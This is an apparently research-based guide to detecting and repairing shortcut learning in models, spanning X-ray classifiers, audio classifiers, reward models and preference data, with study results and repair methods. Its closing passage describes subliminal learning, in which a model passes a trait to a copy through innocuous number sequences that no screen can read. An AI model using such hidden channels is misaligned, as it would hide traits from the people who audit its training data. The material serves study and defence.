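The amount of training data may also change which feature a model uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model adopts a complex feature only when the gain in predictive power outweighs the added complexity. More data can therefore move a model from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature, but it can also lead the model to learn complex, unreliable cues. In experiments on partly artificial data, models learned features in the predicted order. If the argument is right, a model trained on a small pilot dataset may use different shortcuts from one trained on the full dataset.

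### Comparing errors where the feature and the label disagree

The cheapest test of reliance needs only a trained model and some held-out examples:

1. Sort the examples by their correct label and by whether they have the feature.
2. Among the positive examples, compare the share of cases the model misses with and without the feature.
3. Among the negative examples, compare the share of false alarms with and without it.
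4. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients, annotators or other clusters.

A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs should miss more of them in patients without drains, and raise more false alarms in patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Extra misses alone could mean only that collapsed lungs are harder to see in patients without drains, but that would not explain extra false alarms. But patients with drains may differ in other ways that affect the model's predictions, so the test cannot prove that the drain is responsible.

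The most informative examples are often scarce. Pérez-García and colleagues had 16 real images of a drain without pneumothorax, so the standard error of a false-alarm rate near 50% would be 12.5 percentage points.

Hermann and colleagues avoided both problems by using Waterbirds, a dataset of images that combine birds from one set of photographs with backgrounds from another. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they disagreed.

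Suppose the bird indicates the correct label 99% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 (99/9) that the bird is right, so an ideal classifier would follow the bird in every such case. The network's accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or turned the background grey, which suggests that the availability of the background contributed to its errors. Pre-training on ImageNet helped, but pre-trained networks were still sensitive to these changes.

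*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a variant that masks images to show the model only the object or only the shortcut, then subtracts its accuracy on shortcut-only images from its accuracy on object-only images. The masked images may look unlike anything in the training data, which could lower either accuracy and make the difference harder to interpret.

### Editing the feature and nothing else

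Counterfactual edits provide stronger evidence because each example serves as its own comparison:

1. Choose examples with the feature and remove it. Choose others without it and add it.
2. Check that the correct label is unchanged, and measure the other candidate features before and after the edit.
3. Make a control edit of similar size that leaves the feature alone.
4. Run the model on every version, and calculate the change in its output for each example.
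5. Average the changes, compare them with those from the control edits, and calculate a confidence interval by resampling clusters.

If the output changes only when the feature does, this model responds to the feature on these inputs. The feature may still be legitimate evidence, as insults were in CivilComments.

The second step matters because an edit can easily change two features at once. Suppose a model predicts the probability that raters will prefer an answer to a fixed alternative. Here are its predictions for four versions of one answer:

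| | 300 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| With a list | 80% | 62% |
| Without a list | 78% | 60% |

An editor removes the list from the longer version, which also shortens it by 100 words, and the prediction falls from 80% to 60%. Removing the list alone lowers the prediction by only 2 points, and the change in length accounts for the other 18, so attributing the whole drop to the list would greatly overstate how much the model relies on lists.

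The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the editor replaces the list in the shorter version with 100 extra words of prose, the prediction rises from 62% to 78%, and lists seem to lower the prediction. Creating all four versions fixes this by allowing each feature to change while the other stays fixed.

*Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to simulate how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, reports two measures for this kind of test. The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label changes after the edit. The probability delta is the average absolute change in the probability of the original label. On one test set, a Qwen model had a flip rate of 11% when the researchers fine-tuned all of it, but 0% when they trained only its output layer.

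Counting label flips misses cases where a model responds to a feature without changing its predicted label, for example when the probability of that label falls from 95% to 70%. Averaging the absolute changes in probability ignores direction, so random fluctuations count as reliance even if they would cancel out in an ordinary average. It is safer to also report the signed average and subtract the effect of the control edit.

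### Retraining with a stronger or weaker correlation

Editing tests a finished model. Retraining tests whether the correlation in the data causes the problem:

1. Create versions of the training set in which the correlation is stronger, unchanged or absent. Keep their size and the share of each label the same.
2. Train several models on each version from different random starting points.
3. Test them all on the same examples, in which the feature and the label are unrelated.
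4. Compare the differences between versions with the differences among models trained on the same version.

If models make more errors on examples where the feature and label disagree as the correlation between the two grows in the training data, the training process causes models to rely on the feature. A particular finished model still needs its own test, because this result is about the training process. Dropping examples to change one correlation can also change others, such as the one between hospital and label, so either change could explain an improvement.

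Retraining experiments on language models give varied results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three fine-tuning methods on maths, instruction-following and questions about documents, with spurious correlation at 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was consistently best. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a more consistent effect in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. With stronger spurious correlations, these models recalled fewer facts correctly and were less likely to indicate when they did not know an answer.

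### Shortcut testing on chest X-rays

These tests are harder to interpret when a feature is partly legitimate evidence, as age is for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore count a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their method, ShorT, varies how much information about age a model encodes and measures whether the model's fairness changes.

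Their main example is a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. To measure how much the trained network encoded age, they froze it and used its last internal layer to predict patients' ages. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age, although it wasn't trained to.

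The unfairness score measures how the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. It comes from logistic regression, so a score of 0 means no steady change and 0.01 means the odds change by about 10% per decade of life. The original models for three X-ray findings scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

The experiment then had four steps:

1. They added a second output to the network, which predicted age from the same internal layers.
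2. They scaled the training signal from this output. A positive scale pushed the network to encode more about age, and a negative one pushed it to encode less.
3. They trained 125 models, using 25 scales and five random starting points for each.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's error in predicting age and its unfairness, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

A larger error means the model encodes less about age. If age is a shortcut, models with larger errors should be fairer, so the correlation should be negative.

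The team repeated the experiment on two altered training sets. For the biased set, they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced set, they dropped patients until the ages in the two groups roughly matched.

| Training set | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
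| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The relationship was much stronger in the biased set and was not significant in the balanced one, as expected if the method detects shortcuts. The biased set would have looked best on an ordinary accuracy check. Its average AUC was 0.901, compared with about 0.88 for the other two sets, because age helped the biased models predict the label.

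The results also show that encoding a feature is different from using it. Among models that encoded age about equally well, predicting it with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average unfairness of 0.0016 (a 1.6% difference in performance per decade of age), and those trained on biased data had an average of 0.0384 (a 47% difference per decade).

Other research supports this distinction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* cites a finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that spurious features can be easier to extract from models trained on balanced data. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that a feature may affect a model's output before a simple probe can easily recover it. Examining only one layer can also mislead, because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for encoding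 shortcuts in the image models it tested.

ShorT also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts in CheXpert used patients' race as a shortcut. In that case, some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and performed equally well.

The result for acne was less clear. In a collection of skin images, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age strongly. Its unfairness was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher than for the biased X-ray models. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was only −0.18 (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the unfairness. Other possible causes include acne looking different in older patients, or the images including too few of them.

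That conclusion needs caution, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and a p-value just above 0.05 does not rule out an effect. These correlations also do not measure how much harm a shortcut does, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and training more models could make even a tiny effect statistically significant.

The method also requires a record of each patient's age or race, enough patients to measure fairness accurately, and an intervention that changes the encoding over a wide range.

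### Why saliency maps are weaker evidence

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an input that most influence a model's output. Many versions estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map can show which area affects the output, but often not which property of that area matters. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, a drain crossing the lung, or the texture left by a scanner.

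Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, tested several kinds of map on planted features. They added four artefacts that revealed the label: specks of dust, a slight change in colour, distortion at the edges of the image, and a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor. They trained networks on the altered images and tested them on a separate set. These are the accuracies on two of their four datasets:

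| Training images | Everyday photographs (ImageNette) | COVID-19 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No artefact | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| Dust | 88.1% | 35.8% |
| Edge distortion | 84.2% | 35.0% |
| Colour change | 47.5% | 34.1% |
| Sensor pattern | 40.4% | 33.7% |

The dust did not reduce accuracy on the photographs, but it reduced accuracy on the X-rays almost to that of random guessing among three labels. The effect of a planted feature therefore also depends on the rest of the input.

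The researchers then compared the saliency maps of networks trained with and without the artefacts. With one saliency method, the maps differed by an average of 15.9 when one network had trained on images with the sensor pattern, and by 7.5 when both had trained on clean images. The researchers concluded that the maps change enough for people to identify most shortcuts, but the paper's summary says even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect this way.

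Measuring the difference required a second network trained on clean data, which someone auditing a real dataset seldom has. Without that network, the auditor has to judge by eye whether a map is abnormal, and the difference of 7.5 shows that maps vary even between networks trained in the same way. Dust specks and distorted edges may still stand out because of their location, but a colour change or sensor pattern covers the whole image, so it can influence the output at the same pixels as the object.

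Saliency maps are more useful for checking an explanation that other tests already support. Hermann and colleagues trained one network on small birds and another on large ones. Their behavioural tests indicated that the network trained on small birds relied more on the background, and the saliency maps were consistent with this.

### Captioning the sounds behind a decision

The audio equivalent of a saliency map marks the moments that influence a decision, and someone then has to listen to them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automate this step:

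1. They divide a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of segments, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. They estimate the importance of each segment, keep roughly the top 10%, and silence the rest.
3. Six audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, describe what remains.
4. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists five sounds that recur in that class but not in the others.
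5. They keep a sound if at least three of the six audio models identified it.

They tested the method on five classes of sound, each paired with another sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the accompanying sound was present in every example of the class and absent from the rest. They trained a second classifier without the accompanying sound. Both classifiers then identified the class in recordings with and without that sound. The numbers below are changes in average recall (the average of the shares of target and other recordings classified correctly) when the accompanying sound was present:

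| Class and accompanying sound | Classifier trained with it | Classifier trained without it | Relevant sound identified by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | +7.5 points | −9.8 points | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | +13.0 points | +0.6 points | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | +26.8 points | 0.0 points | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | +17.6 points | +8.3 points | "Continuous sound" |
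| Dog, clock | −0.6 points | −3.5 points | None |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a classifier as having learned a shortcut if the change in the first column of numbers was significant. Four of the five classifiers met this criterion. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts but described the wind only as a continuous sound.

The wind result is less certain because the second classifier, which never trained on birds accompanied by wind, also had higher recall on the recordings with wind. Those recordings may be easier to classify. Subtracting the second classifier's gain leaves an advantage of about 9 points from training with wind, the smallest of the four.

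The clock perfectly predicted the dog class in training, yet recall did not fall when it was absent (p = 0.43), and the method did not identify a clock sound. Perhaps a clock is harder to pick out than speech or laughter, but the study did not measure this. With only about 50 test recordings per class, the study could have missed a small reliance on the clock.

For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also listed crowd noise, an explosion and a beep, none of which had been planted. Half of the recordings examined contained music, and the researchers think the audio models incorrectly labeled abruptly cut music as a beep. They see such findings as a way to discover unexpected shortcuts. However, the beep exists only because the method silences most of each recording, so testing whether the classifier uses the music would require removing the music from the recordings.

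## Repairing the data and estimating what the screen missed

Once tests show that a model uses a shortcut, someone has to decide what to do about it. The main options all cost something:

| Repair | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the cue | Strip a news agency's name from its articles | Works only for cues that software can locate, and traces often remain |
| Rebalance or reweight | Drop X-rays until tubes no longer predict the diagnosis | Less data, or less precise estimates |
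| Filter | Remove the examples that the shortcut predicts most easily | Less data, and some good examples go too |
| Add counterfactual examples | Pair an answer with a copy that has no list | Someone must check that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged |
| Collect new data | Look for patients with a drain but no collapsed lung | Slow, and a new source can bring new shortcuts |
| Leave it and document it | Report accuracy separately with and without the feature | The model still fails where the correlation does not hold |

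Leaving a shortcut in place is reasonable if the model will run only where the correlation holds. Namjoo and colleagues point out that discounting a known bias during training does not fix a benchmark that contains it, so the test set needs its own repair or separate scores for each group.

### What rebalancing costs

In the set of 4,758 X-rays described earlier, chest tubes had an odds ratio of 22.2 with pneumothorax. To make the tube uninformative, the share of images with a tube has to be the same under both labels. There are several ways to achieve this by dropping images:

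| Rule | Pneumothorax, tube | Pneumothorax, no tube | No pneumothorax, tube | No pneumothorax, no tube | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,753 | 626 | 266 | 2,113 | 4,758 |
| Four equal groups | 266 | 266 | 266 | 266 | 1,064 (22%) |
| Equal labels, same share of tubes | 266 | 626 | 266 | 626 | 1,784 (37%) |
| Same share of tubes only | 79 | 626 | 266 | 2,113 | 3,084 (65%) |

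The odds ratio is 1 under each of the three rules, apart from rounding in the last. Making all four groups equal is the most common choice, but it discards the most images because the smallest group limits the size of the other three. The last rule keeps almost three times as many images, but only 23% of them show a pneumothorax, and very few of those show a tube.

Reweighting keeps every image and changes how much each one counts in training. Each group's weight is the number of images expected if tube and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. An image with a tube but no pneumothorax gets a weight of 1,009.5/266 = 3.8, and an image with both gets 1,009.5/1,753 = 0.58. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 2,730, so the unequal weights reduce precision as much as losing 43% of the images would.

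Reweighting also relies heavily on the same 266 images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that very large models may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. A model that does this fits its training data perfectly but still uses the tube as a shortcut in new patients' images.

### Filtering out predictable examples

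Filtering needs no table of groups, so it can deal with several features at once. Namjoo and colleagues used it to produce their 476-pair version of TruthfulQA, in four steps:

1. Fit a simple classifier to the six surface features.
2. Give each pair of answers a score that is high if the two answers differ in the same direction as the dataset as a whole, on features to which the classifier gives a lot of weight.
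3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC falls to a chosen limit, such as 0.53.
4. Try putting the removed pairs back one at a time, and keep any that leave the AUC within the limit.

Removing 40% of the pairs increases the standard error of a model's score by about 29%. The six features still predict the answers slightly better than chance (p = 0.048). The benchmark probably also covers a narrower range of cases, because the procedure tends to remove pairs in which the true answer is a legitimate negation.

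An older method, AFLite, trains linear classifiers on embeddings and discards the examples they predict most easily. It can remove shortcuts that nobody has named. But embeddings also represent what a text means, so AFLite may discard examples that are easy to predict because they are clear cases of their label. Screening with the six surface features avoids this problem but covers fewer shortcuts.

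### When the model moves to another shortcut

Shortcut features are often correlated with one another, so a model that can no longer gain from one may rely more on the next. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with the best-known bias of reward models, their preference for long answers. They trained a small language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly, and subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word). They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs for each:

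| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. The penalty caused this, since training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a team that checked only that test and answer length would have thought the repair had worked.

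Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. The experiment does not establish that overconfidence caused the extra errors, because shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that had helped the model.

They also retested a published repair that removes the part of a reward model's score that length can predict. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five ended with a negative correlation, and in three cases it was stronger than before the repair. The same-prompt result matters more in practice, because reward models are used to choose between answers to one prompt. When they used the repaired models to pick the best of several answers, quality fell for two models and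 rose for two others.

The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reveal this kind of failure. It constructs four cases across which every such score is the same, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. The repair works in one case, works with a side effect in another, moves the model to another shortcut in a third, and removes real signal in the fourth. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from. To tell them apart, a team has to train a model with the repaired reward and measure how that model's own answers change, both in quality and in every other suspected feature. The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found no report that included all of these measurements.

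They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and starting from at least two different language models. Tracking protects only against the shortcuts on the list. They also give evidence that length and sycophancy may be linked. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy, although their own training runs showed no significant change in it.

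The repair in these experiments changed the reward, not the data, but rebalancing the data can fail in the same way. If raters favour answers that are both long and confident, matching chosen and rejected answers on length still leaves confidence as a shortcut. After any repair, the team should retrain the model and test how much it uses each flagged feature, including those the original model did not use.

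### Why not balance everything

One problem with balancing every feature at once to try to prevent substitution is that it takes a lot of data. Tubes and three other yes-or-no features, together with the label, would divide the X-rays into 32 groups, and the smallest could easily be empty.

Balancing also removes legitimate evidence, such as the word "amazing" in film reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky warn that a fully balanced text dataset would lose common sense and world knowledge along with its shortcuts. They also argue that balancing single words is not enough, because stronger models find ever smaller correlations. Balancing can therefore remove useful information and still leave shortcuts in the data.

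Balancing a dataset by answer length can overcorrect. Some answers are long because they are padded, and others because they include a necessary step. If a team drops comparisons until longer answers win exactly half the time, it removes the reward for necessary steps as well as for padding. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. If the correction is too large, scaling it down fixes the problem. If the feature carries information about quality, scaling generally does not help, because any correction removes some of that information.

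### Adding ties that isolate the shortcut

A more targeted repair adds examples in which only the shortcut varies. For preference data, these can be tied pairs, in which two equally good answers differ only in the shortcut. A coin toss decides which answer is labeled as preferred, so the shortcut does not predict the label within these pairs. Since both answers have the same content, the pairs should not teach the model anything wrong about quality.

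Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, studied which ties are worth adding. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model implies a score for each answer, based on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Let *m* be the difference between the implied scores of the two answers in a tie. In a simplified model of training, the strength with which a tie pushes against the shortcut depends on tanh(*m*/2). This is 0 when *m* is 0, about 0.10 when *m* is 0.2, and 0.76 when *m* is 2. A tie between answers that the model already scores equally has no effect, so the best ties are the ones that the model gets most wrong:

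1. Train a model on the original comparisons.
2. Take a sample of preferred answers and make a copy of each in which only the shortcut differs.
3. Calculate *m* for each answer and its copy.
4. Keep the ties with the largest *m*, ignoring its sign.
5. Toss a coin for each tie's label, then train a new model on the original comparisons and the selected ties.

A more elaborate method also estimates how each tie would change the whole model. It takes much more computation and did no better on average in the main language-model tests.

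The researchers tested the method on two artificial tasks with a language model of about a billion parameters. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random noise determine which is better, but in the training data seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size, usually favour the better hotel too. In the second, the model should prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one, and the safe answer usually contains more emojis. Each task had 5,000 comparisons and 2,000 candidate ties. The table shows accuracy when the shortcut points the wrong way and when it is unrelated to the correct answer:

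| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, unrelated | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 selected | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without any ties, accuracy on the hotels was 30.5% when the shortcut was reversed and 73.4% when it was unrelated. The unrelated test matters because a model that had learned to prefer hotels with small lobbies would also do well on the reversed test.

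The repair lowered accuracy on data that resembled the emoji training set, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all the ties, but did not lower it on the hotels. Retraining from the beginning worked better than continuing to train the existing model. When the researchers continued training the existing hotel model with all 2,000 ties, it reached only 80.2% on the reversed test and, by their measure, became more sensitive to the irrelevant details than before the repair.

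Ties are easy to create in both tasks because software can replace a lobby size or delete an emoji without affecting anything else. To create ties for flattery or length in real answers, someone has to rewrite the text and confirm that its quality is unchanged. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties for natural data and how many to add. The method also requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

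### Testing the search with planted features

Every repair that targets a particular cue depends on somebody having found it. To estimate how often a screen misses a shortcut, a team can plant some and count how many it finds:

1. Someone who will not run the screen inserts artificial shortcuts into copies of the data, varying their type and strength, and keeps the list secret.
2. The team runs the whole screen, including the stage that proposes candidate features.
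3. The recall is the share of planted features that the screen flags. It should be reported separately for weak and strong features.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a screen finds 18 of 20 planted features, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 68% to 99%. Even if it finds all 20, the true recall could be as low as 86%.

Planted features are also probably easier to find than natural ones. The footnote mark that Spangher and colleagues planted in jokes has an odds ratio of 6.9. Among the ten patterns found in MNLI, only two had a higher odds ratio, and each occurred in less than 2% of the examples with its label. A planted mark is also a single symbol unrelated to the content, unlike a publisher's house style. The person who plants a feature has to think of it first, so the test leaves out shortcuts that nobody would think of.

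The test is more realistic if the planter has a language model lightly rewrite more of the positive texts than the negative ones, which leaves a faint difference in style instead of a mark. Hiding a known natural shortcut is better still. For example, a team could withhold the record of which patients had chest drains and check whether the screen detects the drains from the images. Even then, the screen's language model may have learned about a famous shortcut in training, as with GPT-4o on MNLI, so recall could be lower for unknown shortcuts.

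### Estimating what the search did not find

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose two independent searches of a dataset find 40 and 30 shortcut features, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40 features, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the features, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The searches found 46 between them, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to overlook the same features, as two similar language models might.

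A count does not show whether the missing features matter. Spangher and colleagues therefore estimate their value. They developed the method for criteria of quality, such as whether a story's images contrast, and measured value as the increase in AUC from adding criteria to a model that predicts people's preferences. The same reasoning applies to a search for shortcuts:

1. Let *μ* be the probability that the next proposal is a feature the search has never proposed before. The share of first-time discoveries in the last round estimates it.
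2. The features already discovered account for the remaining 1 − *μ* of proposals. If together they raised the AUC by *G*, they contributed *G*/(1 − *μ*) per unit of probability.
3. Assume that the search tends to find important features first, so that the undiscovered ones are worth no more than this per unit of probability. Their total value is then at most *G* × *μ*/(1 − *μ*).

For example, if 20 of the 200 proposals in the last round are new, *μ* is 0.1. If the search has raised the AUC by 0.009, the undiscovered features would add at most 0.009 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.001.

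The paper's main text defines *G* as the gain from the latest round, but its derivation and tables use the gain from the whole search. The second step requires the whole-search gain, and using only the latest round's gain would usually make the limit too low.

Real searches were much further from finished than this example, with *μ* between 0.28 and 0.61 in their final rounds. For votes on short stories, *μ* was 0.367 and *G* was 0.015, which gives a limit of 0.009. For predicting which press releases journalists would pick up, *μ* was 0.589 and *G* was 0.091, which gives a limit of 0.130, more than the search's total gain so far.

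A plateau in AUC is a better sign that a search is nearly complete than a drop in new proposals. In a search for what makes BBC articles popular, 45% of proposals were new in the first round and 61% in the sixth, although the later rounds added almost nothing to the AUC. On the short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that more criteria would not raise it above 0.668. Controlling for 70 spurious features lowered the AUC of the model trained on the full text from 0.79 to about 0.74, and they estimate that controlling for more would not lower it below 0.73. Undiscovered shortcuts of the kind this search can find might therefore account for another 0.01.

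The team tested the limit by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points and comparing the limit at each point with the search's later gain. The gain stayed within the limit in 18 cases and exceeded it in 12, two of which the team calls borderline. In a footnote, they claim that the limit held in all 30 cases, but their detailed results contradict this. In five of the failures, the search had not yet gained anything, so the limit was zero. From the third round on, the limit held in 13 of 16 cases, but the researchers had stopped each search when its gains levelled off, which made success in the late rounds more likely. The test also covered only quality criteria.

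The result depends on the rule for deciding when two descriptions count as the same feature. In one search, *μ* was 0.73 under one rule and 0.37 under another, which changes the multiplier *μ*/(1 − *μ*) from 2.7 to 0.6. Reporting a range is therefore safer.

The assumption that important features come first is the weakest part of the method. A feature that makes up 1.5% of proposals has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 200 independent proposals, and a rarer one can easily be missed however important it is. Spangher and colleagues calculated how valuable a single missed criterion would have to be to change their conclusions. For short stories, it would have to be worth 22 times as much as the best round of the search, but for jokes, about as much as the best round could be enough. The assumption is probably less safe for shortcuts than for criteria of quality, because a language model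 asked what makes a story good will think of the important things early, while a scanner artefact may be hard to think of however much damage it does.

### Signals that no readable feature captures

Capture-recapture estimates cover only features that a search can describe. On the short stories, Spangher and colleagues used all the criteria they had found to try to reconstruct the scores of the model trained on full texts, but the result had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the real scores. Adding the unexplained part of the scores to the criteria raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, close to the full model's 0.792. The unexplained part therefore predicts votes well, although nobody has described it. It may be taste that readers share but cannot articulate, or include a shortcut spread too thinly across the text to name. The researchers ruled out several other explanations but do not claim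 to have shown that it is taste.

Data written by a language model can contain signals that are even harder to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on what was left. After training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although nothing in the data referred to owls.

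The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. According to the researchers, when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output moves its weights towards the other's, whatever the output is about. A person or an unrelated model therefore could not read the signal from the numbers, and searching for candidate features will not find it. Anyone who trains on generated data should record which model wrote each example, check that model for unwanted traits, and test the trained model's behaviour directly.
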